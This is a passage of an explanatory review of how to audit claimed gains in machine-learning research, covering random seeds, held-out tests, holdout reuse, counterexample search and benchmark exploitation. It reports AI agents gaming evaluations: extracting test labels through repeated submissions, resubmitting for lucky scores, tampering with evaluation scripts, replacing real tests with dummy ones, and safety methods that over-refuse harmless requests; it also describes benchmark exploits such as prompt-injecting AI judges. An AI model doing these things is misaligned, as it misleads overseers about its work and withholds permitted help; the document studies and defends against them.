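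Later work has mostly supported ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a successor that replaces the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules at equal size and found that neither was consistently better. Separate modules did slightly better on sudoku, while shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1.

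However, TRM still keeps two internal states, one for its current answer and one for its working. When its developer merged them, accuracy on hard sudokus fell from 87.4% to 71.9%, which suggests that some kind of hierarchy matters. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) then described a single-state version that beat TRM by 3.8 points on those sudokus. Some parts of its state change quickly and others slowly, and it reads the answer only from the slow parts. The two modules therefore look unnecessary, but a mixture of fast and slow updating may still help on some puzzles. A removal test compares a component with whatever replaces it, so a lower score may only mean that the replacement was poor.

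### New random seeds

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this affects claimed gains in mathematics. One popular test, AIME 2024, is a school competition with 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds, and moving the same model to different hardware changed the score by up to 8 points.

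They then retested models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, running each model ten times on the AIME papers. Several of these started from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The table gives average scores in percent for some of them, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
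| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. Of the models built on this starting point, they found a solid gain across the tests only in DeepScaleR. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from models without prior training in reasoning, and so did supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions.

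Their conclusion that STILL-3 shows no significant improvement is harsher than their AIME 2024 figures justify. The ± figures describe single runs, and an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points has a standard error of about 2.3, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain it. The stronger objection is that the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 questions. Rerunning AIME 2024 with new seeds can't reveal that weakness, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

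Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests, but not all researchers use that many. Glass and colleagues used two seeds for their main sudoku comparison, published a year and a half later.

### Which changes are fair

Almost any gain disappears if the auditor changes enough conditions. A failure under a changed condition can refute a claim only if the claim covers that condition. Otherwise, the test only shows users where the gain stops. For example, it is fair to test a kernel offered as a faster ReLU on negative inputs, because ReLU's only effect is to set negative numbers to zero.

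It is harder to decide whether an audit should also vary the input's dimensions. Zhang and colleagues varied the values but kept the dimensions fixed, because they considered writing a kernel for one size normal engineering. One of GPT-5.5's kernels processes exactly 64 channels. Because that number is fixed in advance, the compiler can write out every step and hold intermediate results in the GPU's fastest memory, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. KernelBench's prompt includes both the dimensions and the way the test values are drawn, so the information given to the model doesn't justify treating the two differently. A better reason is that a developer usually knows a network's dimensions before running it but does not know the data.

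Lange and colleagues made the opposite choice and timed their kernels on dimensions that the search had not used, arguing that real programs have to handle inputs of many sizes. Kernels for layer normalisation and for a small digit-recognition network lost some of their advantage, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept it. Both tests are fair, but for different claims. A kernel that is no faster at other sizes can still be called faster at the original size, but not a faster replacement for PyTorch's function.

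An undisclosed fixed size can also be dangerous. Another GPT-5.5 kernel adds up 128 terms, which is correct for the test. The network's default setting needs 512, so the kernel would silently leave out three quarters of the terms there. Both language models that reviewed the code classified this as cheating, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them. Their ruling is reasonable for the speed claim at size 128, but anyone who publishes such a kernel should state the size or make the program reject others.

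The right baseline also depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs full 32-bit precision will not switch on TF32, so the slower PyTorch is the right comparison for them, provided the new kernel keeps full precision too. Zhang and colleagues did not use a potentially stronger baseline, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. They say that it fails on some programs and that a compiled baseline would have widened the gap on the more complex tasks. A claim that names only "PyTorch" could mean PyTorch at full precision, with TF32, or compiled.

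Some claims hardly depend on the baseline. Baronio and colleagues report that training raised their model's average speedup over uncompiled PyTorch from 0.53 to 1.10. A stronger baseline could easily lower the 1.10 figure below 1 and refute the claim that the model beats PyTorch. But it would also lower the untrained model's figure, so the claim that training helped would probably still hold.

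## Hidden tests and transfer to new tasks

A method can keep its gain when auditors change the baseline, seed or input values and still work only on the tasks used to develop it. A research agent that tries hundreds of variants keeps the ones that score best on those tasks, including any that score well only because of quirks in the tasks. To check whether the gain transfers to other tasks, auditors use held-out tests that the agent has never seen.

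Held-out tests can be close to the original tasks or far from them. Suppose an agent has found a way to train a small chatbot to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads, and the agent used one collection of such documents in its search. An auditor could change any of the following.

| What changes | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cases | Unused documents from the same collection | The gain came from luck or from details of particular documents |
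| The dataset | Documents that another group collected | The method relies on a pattern peculiar to the first collection |
| The format | An assistant that reads email and can also send it | The chatbot learned to handle one kind of test |
| The model | A chatbot four times as large, trained the same way | The method corrects a weakness that only the small model has |
| The setting | Real users and real attackers | The tests left out something that matters in use |

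The order is approximate, since a method that fails on a new dataset may still work on a larger model. If the claim covers one chatbot and one document collection, testing on unused documents from that collection is enough. Anyone who claims a general defence needs evidence from all five kinds of test.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes a search whose results went through several such tests. The agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model (the teacher) had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one (the student) had 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was

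performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% right, and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

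The agents had no direct access to the test labels, but 0.97 is not a held-out result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. This in effect made the test set a validation set, the data used to choose between methods. Some agents also extracted labels from the server by submitting each of the two possible answers to a question in turn, with their other predictions unchanged, and seeing which one raised the score. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next one and repeated the process.

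A better test was to try two of the best methods on other tasks, checking answers to maths problems and checking computer programs. The researchers allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the judgements the student made before any training, and these were much poorer for code. The failure therefore shows that the method needs a student that is already fairly good at the task.

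When agents searched directly on maths and coding, they found ways to score well that had nothing to do with the teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct and told the student always to choose it. On coding, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones.

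These shortcuts also show how a held-out test can fail. Each task had a second test set from a different or harder source, which for maths was a set of AIME competition problems absent from the main collection. Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on these tests. The most common answer is probably a good guess on AIME too, because only the right answers agree with one another. An auditor should therefore assemble a held-out test differently from the original, since new questions alone may leave the shortcut intact.

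The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. The trial changed the model, the data and the training software together, so we can't tell which of them removed the gain. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly by making it choose between two replies with a single letter. They may be right, but until someone tries a better way, the evidence supports a gain only on small models.

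### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a follow-up at Anthropic with tighter controls. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. They never saw the test questions and received only a total score for each benchmark, so they could no longer extract labels by changing one answer at a time.

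The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train a small model to behave better, as measured by three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares by a *geometric mean*, which multiplies m numbers and takes the m-th root. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. If any share is zero or negative, the score is zero, so an agent can't win by exploiting a single benchmark.

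According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Those figures come from the benchmarks that guided the search, and each is the best of many attempts, so they probably overstate the gain. The agents did not know which benchmark the researchers had kept hidden for each failure. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

Some hidden benchmarks were closer to the scored ones than others. The hidden test for power seeking used unused games from the same collection of text adventures, while the one for hallucination used a different dataset. The format changed for only two of the ten failures. One was prompt injection (the hidden instructions in the earlier example), where the hidden test had the model act as an agent with tools.

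The researchers then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They ran conversations of one, three and five turns, and the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. They had chosen which methods to audit by picking, from the leaders, the one with the highest hidden-benchmark score. Chen and colleagues therefore rightly treat the hidden benchmark as part of the selection and only Petri as the test. They also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They measured those gains with the hidden benchmark, so that result is slightly less independent than the Petri results.

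For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four points in the ranking. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered the score to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for the middle method and 2.1 for the winner. The later part of the search raised the benchmark score but did little to improve behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues point out that four methods per failure are too few to show that the benefit levels off. Still, a method with twice the benchmark gain is not necessarily twice as good.

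### Optimising a single benchmark

The researchers tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered by scoring one team on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When they tested each team's winner on the other scores in the suite, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

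Some methods raised the score simply by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A safety gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement until someone also tests the method on other benchmarks and on harmless requests.

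### What the August tests could not detect

The full results show drops in some capability scores, although Anthropic's summary states that the methods improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The evaluator tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the school mathematics score fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. All ten methods passed because, with 200 or 300 questions per test, the check usually rejects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

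A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, also checked the agents' work for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that approved proposals; some methods fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of something that already worked, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result.

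A held-out test protects well against lucky re-runs, but less well against imitated formats if the hidden benchmark has the same format. The figure of 39 includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

The method can't address failures that have no benchmark, and the researchers did not check whether the gains last through further reinforcement learning. In a test on a production-grade model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is a result of that search, and a different test would be needed to show that the improvement transfers.

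### A research agent that rewrote its own code

Testing a claim about a research agent requires new tasks for the agent to work on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting a research agent's code. Each version of the agent worked on a fixed set of tasks and saw only public scores. The system then tested the agent's final solutions on private data and averaged the results into a grade. A second agent read the grades and proposed the next rewrite, and the system kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far.

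In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The private data clearly helped AIDE² reject rewrites that a system relying on public scores could have accepted. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public scores.

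The grade had guided the whole search, so it could not confirm the gain. Part of the rise may also have come from a patch in one of the rewrites. The scoring script for one task failed every test case if any single case crashed, and the patch prevented this. It was legitimate, but it could raise the grade without making the agent a better researcher. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the first version, two later ones and the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks. The figures after ± are standard errors.

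| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench, %) | Weather model (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

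The final version beat the first on all four benchmarks by at least two and a half standard errors, which is good evidence that the improvement transfers. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on the programming contests. On machine-learning contests and research code, the difference is about one standard error or less. The weather benchmark is the only one from a field unlike the original tasks, and it is a single task run three times. The two rewrites accepted after version 47 also raised the grade, but only the programming contests show a further gain from them.

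Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the original tasks. They tested 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a program that trains a neural network. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster when timed alone but, in the training program, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the first version to 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final one. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

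That is a fall from 21 to 12 of the 38 combinations, and the final version has three fewer than the human-built agent. The fall is encouraging because nothing in the grade rewarded it. But the definition also counts honest kernels that work badly in a larger program, and an agent that never sped anything up would have a rate of zero, so the rate should appear next to the speedups that survived. Weco's researchers chose the benchmarks and ran all these tests on their own product, using agents from one of their three runs. No outside group has repeated the tests yet.

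### How hidden tests wear out

Each score from a hidden test reveals something about its contents. If a person or agent uses the score to choose the next method, the test gradually becomes part of the development data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with artificial data whose labels were random, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. After an analyst used the hidden data to help choose which variables to include, the resulting method scored more than 63% on the same data.

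A test can become unreliable much faster when people use earlier scores to choose which methods to test next. If someone fixes k methods in advance and tests them all on the same n cases, the largest error in any score grows like √(log k ÷ n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k ÷ n).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that raises a score on hidden answers faster than picking the best of many random submissions. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list would score about 61% on the hidden answers but still 50% on new questions.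 The best single list would score only about 52.6% on the hidden answers.

People don't usually do this. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, and found little overfitting. Research agents are a greater concern because those in the April study extracted individual labels, and agents can make far more submissions than a human team.

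### Giving the agent less information

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, in which the analyst can query the hidden data only through a program called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a method and its score on the training data. If the hidden score is close to the training score, the program only confirms the match. If the gap is larger than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. An analyst who rarely overfits therefore learns very little about the hidden cases, so the number of queries allowed can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases.

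The guarantee holds only while the number of overfitted methods stays below a limit proportional to n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents this limit as a drawback. The limit matters for research agents because they can produce many methods that look good only on the training data, and each one counts toward it.

Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new leaderboard score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many methods they submit. The April study's label extraction would rarely work against the Ladder, because changing one answer among thousands moves the score by much less than the margin.

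With the Ladder, the error in the best published score grows no faster than the cube root of (log k ÷ n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test cases. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by about a quarter, while √(k ÷ n) grows 32-fold. The bound is loose, though. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 cases, it is about 12 percentage points before any constant factor. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the Ladder did much better, with error no larger than chance alone would produce.

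Participants can weaken this protection by pooling what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that someone with M accounts makes the organiser need roughly M times as many test cases for a given accuracy. Nine agents who share a forum are like one person with nine accounts, so the organiser should treat them as one participant with one best score.

These mechanisms rely on future cases coming from the same source as the hidden ones. They stop an agent from learning which particular answers are correct, but they can't stop it from using a shortcut that works throughout the collection, such as choosing the most common answer to a maths problem.

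The simplest measure is to limit the number of submissions, but the limit may have to be very strict. In the April study, caps suppressed the cheating only when they allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but cheated in the same ways. Coarse feedback, such as pass or fail, makes each submission less informative, but it also gives an honest agent less information to work with.

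Using fresh cases for each round removes the leak altogether, if the test owner can get enough of them. Splitting an existing test between rounds is a poor substitute because the scores become too noisy to detect a small gain. If the owner divides 4,000 questions into ten sets of 400, the standard error of a score near 50% rises from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. New cases are easy to produce when a program can generate and check them, as with random inputs to a kernel, but they are expensive when people have to label each one. An owner with a limited supply can let the agent use some cases during the search and keep the rest hidden for one final measurement.

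## Searching for the cases where the gain fails

A held-out test measures the gain on cases that someone collected without looking for trouble. An auditor can also go looking for the cases where the new method does worst. For each input x, let

D(x) = u_new(x) − u_old(x)

where u is whatever the claim measures, such as accuracy or speed, with higher values better. The attacker searches for a valid x with D(x) ≤ 0, an input on which the new method ties with the old one or loses to it.

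A single input where the gain fails refutes a claim that the gain holds in every case, but not a claim about the average, because an auditor searching for failures finds them far more often than an ordinary user does. To draw any conclusion about the average, the auditor has to work out what the failing inputs have in common and then count how many inputs in a random sample share that feature.

### Rare failures

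Suppose the new method fails on one input in 10,000. The chance that 300 random tests include a failure is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3%. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests. A guided search needs far fewer if the auditor has a good idea of where the failure lies.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that tries to break programming contest programs by finding permitted inputs that they answer incorrectly. Some of these programs compare long strings by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the strings, and go wrong when two different strings have the same hash. If there are a billion possible hashes, two random strings have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching. But an attacker who has read the program can hash many random strings and look for any two that match. About 37,000 strings give an even chance of a match, because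 they form almost 700 million pairs. The agent used this method against some programs and a more mathematical one against others. Only about 0.4% of the programs had this weakness, but the agent broke every program that did.

### Ways to guide the search

The simplest method is to try *boundary values*, since programmers often make mistakes at the edges of the permitted range. If a program accepts lists of 1 to 100,000 numbers, the auditor tries a list of one number, a list of 100,000, a list of identical numbers, and a list of numbers so large that their sum may not fit in an ordinary integer.

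The auditor can also find errors without knowing the correct answer, by checking rules that must hold when an input changes in a known way. This technique is called *metamorphic testing*. For example, adding a road to a network can never make the shortest route between two places longer. The auditor runs a route-finding program, adds a road and runs it again. If the second route is longer, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

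Earlier near-failures can also guide the search. The auditor measures D on a batch of inputs, keeps those with the smallest values, alters them slightly and repeats. If a new delivery planner saves 20 minutes on a typical day but only 4 on a day with many cancelled orders, the next batch should contain more cancellations. This works when D shrinks gradually on the way to a failure, but it can't find a failure if D stays large on neighbouring inputs. When a program's answers are either right or wrong, the search needs another signal. The attacking agent in *Solvita* (2026) scores each round by how many of its inputs were valid, how many of those broke the program and how badly. It also keeps a catalogue of earlier bugs and the attacks that exposed them.

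Finally, an AI system can read the method and work out what would break it. CodeHacker's agent forms a theory about a program's weakness, checks it on a small input, and writes a second program to generate a large input. If the attack fails, the agent sees the result and tries again. Shi and colleagues tested the agent on programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the contest's stricter ones. With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent broke 65% of them, compared with 24% when the same model answered without reasoning first.

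In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,046 contest programs that had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. With one attempt at each program, the best model judged 90% to be faulty and found a valid counterexample for 77%. In about one case in eight, it judged the program faulty but did not find a valid counterexample. All of these programs were faulty, so even the best model's failure to find a counterexample does not show that a program is correct.

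Deng and colleagues also trained a small model for the job, and their first attempt shows that an auditor can hack its own reward. They rewarded the model only for correctly judging whether a program was faulty, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The model earned more reward while almost ceasing to run tests, going from about five tool calls per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on other programs stayed below 60%. They then offered only 0.05 points for a correct verdict of "faulty" and 0.75 for an input that broke the program. Training with these rewards raised the model's success at finding counterexamples from 41% to 63%.

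### Patches that passed and then failed

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in a benchmark that AI developers often cite when claiming progress. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 requests to fix or change open-source Python software. An AI agent writes a patch for each request, which counts as solved if the patch passes tests taken from the project. The project's developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that the developer didn't make.

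A language model first wrote extra tests for each task. The team then identified the lines of code that the correct patch affects, and the model wrote tests for any that no test had run. Next, the model wrote *mutants*, which are plausible patches that pass the existing tests but are meant to be wrong. Three language models voted on whether each mutant was wrong, and the system wrote new tests to reject those that were. The initial tests caught at least one bad patch on 190 tasks. Covering the missing lines raised this number only to 198, while adding the mutants raised it to 251. The mutants probably helped more because a test can run a line of code without checking its result.

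Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new ones. In one task, the software had to give a password to another program as text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

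Under the new tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. It had led the second-place agent by 1.4 points and now trailed it by 3.2. If the new tests are right, anyone who had claimed an improvement based on that lead would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

### False counterexamples

The team inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference solution that a correct patch need not share. It corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

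The original tests have the same fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks as overspecified, meaning their tests can reject a patch over something the task never asked for. The share was 13% among tasks that a programmer could complete within 15 minutes and 58% among those that need more than an hour. The benchmark therefore rejects some good patches and accepts some bad ones, so the top agent's true score could differ from both 78.8% and 62.2%.

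Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, conclude that a difference from the reference solution is only a reason to compare the patch's behaviour with what the task requires. They recommend recording unresolved cases as uncertain. They also warn that a test written by an AI model may be based on the same misreading of the task as the patch it checks.

For contest programs, Shi and colleagues accept a counterexample only if it meets three conditions:

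- the input obeys the rules of the problem
- a trusted solution handles it correctly
- the program under attack fails on it

A separate program, the validator, checks whether inputs follow the rules. Before using the validator, the agent tries to break it with illegal inputs it should reject and unusual legal ones it should accept. This precaution is worthwhile because about 29% of the test inputs in CodeContests, an established collection of contest problems, broke their problems' rules.

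Noisy measurements, such as running times or the scores of trained models, also produce false counterexamples by chance. Suppose a new method is claimed never to do worse than the old one, and the two in fact tie on all 1,000 inputs tested. At a one-sided 2.5% significance level, about 25 inputs will look like losses. The auditor must measure each of these again and ignore the first result, because bad luck in that result singled the input out.

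One more test at the same level would still leave 0.6 false losses on average, and a 46% chance of at least one. If the auditor instead retests each of the 25 inputs at the 0.1% level, the chance that any false loss survives falls to about 2.5%. The stricter test needs more measurements per input to avoid discarding real losses, but the auditor has only 25 inputs left to measure. A search that follows near-failures needs this check even more, because it keeps returning to inputs that did badly only by chance.

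### Attacking the scorer

The attacker can also test the benchmark instead of the new method, by checking whether someone could earn the score without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that automates this kind of attack. BenchJack, released in May 2026, directs an AI coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages.

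It begins with *reconnaissance*, reading the benchmark's code and mapping every place where the scorer handles something the tested agent controls. During the *flaw scan*, it checks the design for eight known classes of flaw and records where each occurs and how serious it is. In *exploit construction*, it builds an agent that scores as high as possible without solving any task. This agent must run the benchmark in the official way and may use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

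| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can change how the scorer works |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can read or download the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs text supplied by the agent as a program |
| Prompt injection | An AI judge obeys instructions hidden in the agent's answer |
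| Weak string matching | An answer that lists many possibilities counts as correct |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer skips a check or fails to count a crash as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on a report that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require |

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified. It reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The reach of the flaws matters more than their number, since many affected only one task while a single isolation failure could expose a whole benchmark. Flaws that no exploit used remain unconfirmed, so some of the 219 may be harmless in practice.

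A second AI agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack attacked again and often found a way around them. BenchJack's success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of attack and repair on those four, and the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell below 10% on each. It reached zero on WebArena, which tests the use of websites, and OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. On other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, the scorer relies on results from an environment the agent can alter, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these need a redesign.

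A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no exploit, but one may still exist. The same coding tool, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the repairing, so a flaw that it tends to overlook could have survived all three rounds. Benchmark designers can also use a check from the team's 30-question checklist that takes less work: they submit empty answers to every task, and any task that awards points for them has a flaw.

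### Locking the evaluator

The most direct fix for an isolation failure is to calculate the score with a clean copy of the scoring code that the agent can't reach. Atinafu and Cohen tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* (March 2026), using three machine-learning tasks. Agents built on two small, older language models could edit the files in their workspace, including the evaluation script. Nobody told them to cheat, but in about half the runs they changed how the script calculated or reported the score.

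Locking the evaluator reduced successful tampering to zero because edits to the agent's copy could no longer affect the result, but the median run took about 25% to 31% longer. The tampering rate of one half may not apply widely, because the runs were split evenly between two agent designs and most of the tampering could have come from one of them.

Locking the evaluator does not stop an agent from training on the test data. These agents never tried that, but Atinafu and Cohen ran a scripted attacker that tried both kinds of cheating. It still accessed the test data in every run when only the evaluator was locked, and it still tampered with the evaluator in every run when only the test data was blocked. Both attacks failed only when both protections were in place.

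### Whether the gain used the flaw

A particular gain may be legitimate even if the scorer can be exploited. BenchJack can earn a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified without fixing any software, but an agent that scores 70% there may have written every patch honestly. The score alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the auditor needs to inspect the agent's saved outputs and logs, or fix the flaw and score the same outputs again.

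Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had found roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fixes in the projects' histories. Removing those answers leaves a score of about 61%. That is a low estimate of what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without the history.

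An attempted exploit is a good reason to distrust the agent, but it does not prove that the score is false, because the attempt may have failed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes an audit of 1,300 runs by agents on very long software tasks. In 132 of them, the submitted work contained an attempt to bypass the scorer, but none of these attempts earned any reward. One agent emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones, but the scorer rebuilt its tests from the specification before using them.

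### Proof instead of search

Search can find a failure, but it can't rule failures out without trying every input. A proof can rule them out if someone can state precisely what the program should do. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that tries to prove a GPU kernel equivalent to its PyTorch specification for every input, and rejects the kernel if the proof fails.

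LARK uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A fixed translator turns the kernel into a Lean description of what each instruction does to the GPU's memory. The system then looks for *data races*, in which one thread writes to a memory cell while another uses it, with nothing to control the order. If there are none, AI agents divide the kernel into segments, prove that the division changes nothing, and prove that the segments together compute what the specification requires. Lean checks every proof, so an agent's mistake can't get a false proof accepted.

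The team tested ten kernels adapted from software used to train and run language models. LARK verified nine. It rejected the tenth because one thread reads a cell that another may be writing. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless and no test of its output would show it. The team also made 42 faulty versions of kernels that LARK had verified, each with one small change, and LARK rejected all of them.

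A rejection does not prove that a kernel is wrong. None of the AI models the team tried could complete the proof for one kind of convolution, and the team found no error in the kernel. Proofs also take a lot of computation. For five more complex kernels, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time but read an average of 107 million tokens (word fragments) per kernel.

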